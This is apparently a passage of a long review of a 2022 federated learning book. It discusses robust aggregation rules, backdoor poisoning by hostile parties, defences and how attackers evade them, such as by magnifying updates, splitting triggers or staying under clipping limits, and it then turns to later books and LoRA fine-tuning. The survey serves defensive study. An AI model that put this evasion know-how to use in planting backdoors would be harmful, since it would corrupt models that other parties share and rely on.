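Here $n_k$ is the party's number of samples and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that it sends a useful update. A party with 100 samples and a probability of 0.5 is weighted as if it had 50. AFA eventually blocks parties that keep sending bad updates. Past good behaviour does not protect an update from the filter, so behaving well for a few rounds first does not help an attacker get past it.

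FoolsGold also uses the history of each party's updates, but it looks for parties whose updates are too similar. Attackers with a common goal push the model in the same direction, whereas updates from honest parties with different data vary more. FoolsGold measures how closely the directions of the updates agree (cosine similarity) and gives less weight to parties whose updates are closely aligned. It could therefore also give less weight to two honest parties with very similar data.

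| Rule | What it relies on | Bad parties tolerated among eight | Work for the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Honest updates lie close together | 2 | Grows with the square of the number of parties |
| Median, trimmed mean | An honest majority | 3 | Grows in proportion to the number of parties |
| Bulyan | A large honest majority | 1 | Repeated runs of Krum |
| Zeno | Suitable data at the aggregator | No limit given | One test of the model per update |
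| AFA | Honest parties in the majority | No limit given | One comparison per update, repeated after each removal |
| FoolsGold | Attackers resemble each other | No limit given | Compares the parties' histories |

### Clipping and noise against backdoors

An attacker usually has to magnify its update to plant a backdoor. Suppose ten parties have nearly finished training and the honest changes cancel out. The attacker wants to lower one weight from 4.03 to 3.98. A change of −0.05 in its own update would shift the average by only −0.005, so it sends −0.5.

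Norm clipping counters this by shrinking any update $v$ that is longer than a limit $c$:

$$v \leftarrow v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 0.1, the attacker can move this weight by at most 0.01 per round and needs five rounds instead of one. The aggregator can also add a little random noise to the updates, which can disrupt a weak backdoor. Rawat and colleagues call this "weak differential privacy". Attackers have evaded such defences, for example by keeping their updates small throughout training or by splitting the trigger among several parties.

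### LEGATO

The book's other chapter on hostile parties, *Dealing with Byzantine Threats to Neural Networks* by Zhou, Baracaldo and colleagues (2022), shows that comparing parties' updates can fail badly when their data differ. In the experiment, 25 parties each had 1,000 images of handwritten digits. When every party held images of only one digit, Krum and the median did poorly even without an attack, because they treated honest parties with rare digits as outliers.

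Zhou and colleagues propose LEGATO, which keeps every update but smooths it layer by layer. The idea came from a pilot study with ten parties, two of which sent random noise. The noise made the gradients of some layers fluctuate from round to round much more than those of others. LEGATO therefore relies more on past gradients in the layers that fluctuate most.

The aggregator stores every party's gradients from the last $m$ rounds. For each layer it measures the size of the parties' gradients in each stored round, relative to the size of their full gradients. The less this number varies, the higher the weight $w_l$ it gives the layer. It then replaces party $p$'s gradient for layer $l$ in round $k$ with

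$$G^*_{p,l} = w_l\, G^k_{p,l} + \frac{1 - w_l}{m - 1} \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} G^{k-j}_{p,l}$$

and averages the results over all the parties. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of parties, but storage can be a burden. With 25 parties and ten stored rounds, the aggregator holds 250 full gradients.

In the main noise test, each party again had examples of only one digit, and four of the 25 sent random gradients. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20, LEGATO was much more accurate than Krum and the median, and slightly better than plain averaging. At 100 it still beat Krum and averaging, but it overtook the median only after 175 rounds, and only slightly. At this higher noise level, LEGATO behaved much like plain averaging when it stored five rounds, and when it stored 30 it learned very slowly and sometimes got stuck oscillating. In a separate test, using a network with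 eight convolutional layers instead of two increased its lead over averaging, though both methods became less accurate.

Another test used an attack called Fall of Empires, in which 11 of the 25 parties sent the honest average with its sign reversed and its size shrunk to a thousandth. Krum failed even though 11 attackers is within its limit, because ten of the twelve distances it added up for each attacker were zero. LEGATO withstood the attack, but so did plain averaging, so this test is weak evidence for LEGATO. Under plain averaging, the merged gradient is (14 − 11 × 0.001) / 25, or about 0.56, times the honest average, so the model still moves in the right direction, with a shorter step.

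The formula also implies a weakness that these tests don't cover. If a hostile party sends the same large gradient every round, the average of its past gradients equals its current one, so LEGATO passes that gradient on unchanged and protects the model no better than a plain average.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that extreme outliers can harm LEGATO, since it rejects no updates, and that it works only for neural networks. The same four researchers had introduced the method a year earlier in *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), where they argued that extreme outliers matter less because they are so obvious. That is reasonable if the aggregator also filters them out, but LEGATO does not. They did not test the method against backdoors in either publication.

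### Hiding the updates or inspecting them

Most robust rules require the aggregator to read each party's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. An aggregator that receives only a total cannot take a median or run Krum. The parties could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a hostile party would skip that step. The book leaves readers to decide whether an aggregator that extracts private data is a greater danger than a party that sabotages the model.

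Researchers are still working on this conflict. *FORTA* (2025) describes schemes in which the aggregator learns how far apart the updates are without seeing them. This suits Krum, which needs only the distances. Other systems, including ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL, build checks into secure aggregation. For example, a party can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update.

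According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), such combined schemes often need heavy computation and communication, or depend on weaker assumptions about whom to trust. Many also enforce only simple rules, such as a size limit. A limit would block the −4.5 that skewed the plain average but not the −0.21 that got past Krum, because four of the six honest values in that example are larger in magnitude.

A trusted execution environment is another option, because the software inside it can inspect updates that its operator cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that researchers have designed robust methods for one such environment, Intel SGX. For a small group of banks that can obtain the hardware, this looks more practical than elaborate cryptography. Truda, the system in the book's chapter on these environments, would not be enough on its own,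 because it supports only averaging rules for merging updates.

### Which rules hold up

Simple rules like Krum and the median still cope well with early attacks such as random noise and reversed gradients, according to *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Later attacks imitate the statistics of honest updates and are harder to detect. LEGATO's main tests therefore used one of the easier kinds of attack.

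Backdoors remain a problem for all of these aggregation rules. In the *BackFed* (2025) tests, the median and trimmed mean did better against a single magnified update but failed against attackers who returned in several rounds. No robust aggregation rule in the comparison reliably stopped attackers who optimised their trigger during training. According to *GuardFed*, rules that evaluate each update, such as Zeno, are more resilient than purely statistical ones.

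*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, found that differences between the parties' data still weaken these defences. One remedy is nearest neighbour mixing, which makes most robust rules optimal when the parties' data differ, according to *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025). Before applying a rule, the aggregator replaces each update with the average of the $N - F$ updates nearest to it, including the update itself. In the nine-party example, this changes Krum's choice from −0.21 to about −0.05, which does less harm but still has the wrong sign.

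Some researchers argue that the attackers in these studies are unrealistically strong, and that many of the strongest are of only theoretical interest. In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) broke several leading defences with purpose-built attacks, but found that real-world federations are highly robust even with simple defences that require little computation.

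Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reached a similar conclusion by testing attacks under more practical conditions. Several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. Studies often assume that a fixed share of attackers takes part in every round, but with phones the aggregator picks participants at random. Suppose it picks 10 of 100 phones, and an attacker wants to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four among them. Chen and colleagues calculate that the attacker must control 71 of the 100. (The exact figure is 69, because the aggregator cannot pick the same phone twice.)

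They also list 14 federated learning platforms, of which only three offer robust rules. One of the three is IBM's, which includes Krum.

Attackers do not always need to coordinate, however. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) got past eight defences with attackers who never communicated with each other. The calculation about phones also does not apply to a small group of banks, where a hostile bank takes part in every round.

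Ludwig and Baracaldo also mention keeping a record of the whole training process that nobody can later disown, a defence that relies on knowing who the parties are. The record makes each party accountable for its updates and the aggregator accountable for how it merged them. This may deter a bank from sabotage, but it does not keep a bad update out of the model.

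## How the book was received and how to use it now

Springer advertises Ludwig and Baracaldo's book on its web page as the "first major book on Federated Learning" and "the standard text on the topic". The first claim is true only if "major" means long, and little evidence supports the second.

### Earlier books and a free survey

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) published a book also called *Federated Learning* in December 2019, two and a half years before Springer's volume. Most of the six authors worked at WeBank, an online bank in Shenzhen. Their book has 189 pages to the Springer volume's 534, and is closer to a long introduction than to a reference work. But it covers how to reward parties for joining, a subject that has no chapter in the 2022 volume. A bank with ten million customers may gain less from a federation than one with a hundred thousand, and it might not join unless the others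 compensate it. Yang and colleagues use economics and game theory to design such incentives.

Springer sells this book too, and released the e-book on 1 June 2022, five weeks before Ludwig and Baracaldo's. Springer also published an edited collection, *Federated Learning: Privacy and Incentive*, in 2020. Baracaldo and Xu cite its chapter on the DLG attack.

The standard reference on federated learning, if there is one, is probably *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a free survey that grew out of a 2019 workshop at Google. Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and more than 50 colleagues posted the first version that December and published the final one, about 200 pages long, in 2021. Other researchers have cited it thousands of times. It covers many of the same topics as the 2022 book, including privacy, hostile participants, fairness and systems, and it defines the cross-device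 and cross-silo settings that Ludwig and Baracaldo also use.

The survey has authors from some 25 institutions, so it depends much less on one company's view than the book does. But it is for researchers, and much of it describes problems that were unsolved when it was written. A bank's engineer who wants to know how to train a decision tree across three companies will find the book more useful.

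### Citations and reviews

Crossref, where academic publishers register their publications and reference lists, counts citations between registered works. Its 2026 records show eight citations for chapter 2, on decision trees, one for chapter 17, on LEGATO, and none for chapter 16, on robust aggregation. These counts are low for chapters published about four years earlier, but they cover only three of the book's 25 chapters and understate its influence for several reasons.

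The volume and its chapters have separate identifiers, so a citation to "Ludwig and Baracaldo, *Federated Learning*" counts toward the volume but not the chapter used. Many readers will also cite the paper behind a chapter instead. For example, *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (Suzumura, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presented work on the subject of chapter 20 three years before the book came out. The titles are almost the same, and all five of the chapter's authors are among the paper's 13. The paper is free, so researchers have little reason to cite the chapter. The same is true of CAFE, LEGATO and TiFL, which all appeared as papers first.

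Crossref also misses most citations in preprints, which matter a great deal in this field. For example, 23 of the 39 references in *Data Leakage in Federated Learning* are to preprints. If many of the papers that cite the book are also preprints, Crossref will miss many of its citations. Crossref does not cover course reading lists, which would be better evidence that the book is a "standard text" than citations in research papers.

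Library holdings are weak evidence of how much the book is used. Texas A&M University's library catalogue lists the e-book, for instance, but universities often buy Springer's e-books in bundles, so a catalogue entry doesn't show that a lecturer asked for the book or that a student opened it.

Signed journal reviews of the book are hard to find. Journals review few technical collections of this kind, so the scarcity doesn't reflect on the book's quality.

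### What later books offer

Less than five months later, Springer published another book on the subject, *Federated Learning: Fundamentals and Advances* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), for readers who may not know machine learning. (This is Yaochu Jin of Bielefeld University, not the Xiao Jin who wrote about CAFE.) The book covers neural networks and basic cryptography before federated learning. Four authors wrote all five chapters together, which makes it easier to read from start to finish than a collection by 47 people.

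They specialise in evolutionary neural architecture search, in which the computer tries many network layouts, keeps the ones that do best and varies them to produce the next generation. In a federation this takes a lot of communication and computation, because each candidate must be trained and tested on the parties' data, so they concentrate on reducing both. Privacy is their other main topic, but a reader worried about hostile parties will need another source.

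That reader could try *Federated Learning: Theory and Practice* (Nguyen, Hoang and Chen, Elsevier, 2024). Three consecutive chapters cover vulnerabilities, adversarial robustness, and attacks that reconstruct data from gradients. Two earlier chapters cover the theory of differential privacy and the guarantees that private algorithms can give. The book's 21 chapters also cover incentives, the valuation of each party's data, the tuning of training settings, and legal questions, which are all missing from Ludwig and Baracaldo's table of contents.

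The Elsevier volume is a natural second opinion on security, but it is not completely independent of the 2022 book. Nguyen and Chen both work at IBM Research, and until 2020 Hoang worked at a laboratory that IBM runs with MIT. Chen also co-wrote the CAFE chapter in the 2022 book. For companies, the Elsevier volume does not replace the older book, because none of its chapter titles mentions decision trees, split learning, finance or medicine.

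Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning: From Theory to Practice*, takes the opposite approach from both collections. It has one author and one mathematical framework, and a preprint is available under an open licence. Jung, who teaches at Aalto University in Finland, gives every party its own model and links parties with similar tasks in a network. A standard way to write this kind of problem is

$$\min_{w_1, \ldots, w_n} \; \sum_{k} L_k(w_k) + \alpha \sum_{(j,k)} A_{jk} \lVert w_j - w_k \rVert^2$$

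$L_k(w_k)$ is the error of party $k$'s model on its own data. The second sum runs over the linked pairs, and $A_{jk}$ is larger when parties $j$ and $k$ have more similar tasks. The factor $\alpha$ sets how similar linked models have to be.

Suppose two parties each have a model with a single weight. The best weight is 2 for the first party's data and 6 for the second's, and their errors are $(w_1 - 2)^2$ and $(w_2 - 6)^2$. With $\alpha = 0$, each party trains alone and gets its own best weight. With $A_{12} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best compromise is 3 and 5. As $\alpha$ grows, both weights approach 4, and the parties end up with a single shared model.

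This is close to the idea behind Fed+, except that each party's model only has to stay close to those of its neighbours in the network, not to a common average. The choice of $\alpha$ and the links then determines how personalised each model is, and cutting a link removes a suspicious neighbour's direct influence. Jung also treats fairness and robustness within this framework, whereas Ludwig and Baracaldo's book covers them in separate chapters by different contributors. Jung is the better choice for a student who wants to understand how the topics fit together, and the pseudocode helps anyone who wants to program the methods.

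*Federated Learning: Foundations and Applications* (Buyya, Mukherjee and Das, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the 2022 book in breadth. Elsevier published it in May 2026, and it covers the basics of machine learning, architectures and systems, security, privacy, and applications. Someone who wants a single broad volume and has no particular interest in IBM's methods or in finance should probably look at this one first.

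### What a text from 2021 leaves out

Chapters 13 and 15, on inference attacks, cite nothing later than 2021. The book's largest gap is the federated fine-tuning of large language models, in which several data owners adapt an existing model to their own texts without pooling those texts.

Some work on this appeared before the book went to press. In *FedNLP* (2021), Lin, He and colleagues tested federated fine-tuning on language models that are small by today's standards. Federated learning research on models with billions of weights began to grow quickly in 2023. That May, in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues used federated training to teach a model with seven billion weights to follow instructions.

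Models of this size change what the parties send. Training and transmitting every weight would be too expensive for most of them, so they leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. In LoRA, the best-known method, the addition to a table of weights $W$ is the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, a party trains and sends only 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in $W$.

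Plain federated averaging gives a slightly wrong result here. Suppose that $B$ and $A$ are single numbers. One party has $B = 1$ and $A = 2$, so its addition, $BA$, is 2. Another has $B = 3$ and $A = 4$, so its addition is 12. The average addition is 7, but an aggregator that averages the $B$s and $A$s separately gets 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, avoid the error by giving all parties the same fixed $A$ and training only $B$. Averaging the $B$s then gives the exact average of the parties' additions, although each party has fewer numbers to adjust. Someone who applied the 2022 book's FedAvg formula to a language model would have no warning of the error.

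### Who should use the book today

The book is still useful to a small group of companies that want to train a model together on tables of customer or patient records. Decision trees remain a sensible choice for such data, the vertical arrangement is common in business, and few other books cover both at length. The chapters on financial crime and portfolio management are also useful because they start from real business problems. The book describes how training collapsed on the portfolio task, a kind of failure that textbooks usually omit.

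For work on phones and sensors, the survey by Kairouz and colleagues is a better starting point than this book. It is free and was written partly by people who had built such systems, although the book's chapter on slow devices is still worth reading for TiFL. Teams that fine-tune language models need papers from 2023 onwards. Newcomers who want to read a whole book will find Jung easier, or Jin and Zhu if they don't yet know what a neural network is.

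On security, the book is most useful for explaining how the methods work. Baracaldo and Xu's questions about who might attack and what an attacker can see are as useful as ever, but anyone choosing a specific defence needs to check it against newer tests of gradient attacks and robust aggregation rules.

The book's dependence on IBM biases its coverage. Springer credits the book to "the leading researchers worldwide", but nobody from Google or WeBank contributed, even though those two companies did much to establish the field. Baracaldo and Xu do cite software and methods from Google, NVIDIA and WeBank. The bias is more in which methods they explain fully and recommend, and these often come from the editors' own team.

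The advantage is that these people built a product together and knew what companies asked for. However, they did not use a common notation. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun write $K$ for the number of local steps between messages, while Joshi and Wang, two chapters later, write $\tau$. This and the conflicting uses of "horizontal" and "vertical" make it risky to combine formulas from different chapters without checking what each symbol means.

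Price is another reason to read selectively. Springer charges $129 for the e-book, $169.99 for a printed copy and $29.95 for a single chapter, before tax, so the e-book is cheaper for anyone who wants five or more chapters. A company planning a federation could buy the chapters on decision trees, leaks of training data and vertical learning for $89.85. A reader without a budget or a university library can get much of the technical content from the free papers the chapters are based on, starting with IBM's 2020 white paper for the overall design and the Truex paper for combining noise with encryption. That reader would miss the comparisons between methods, which are the main thing the chapters add.
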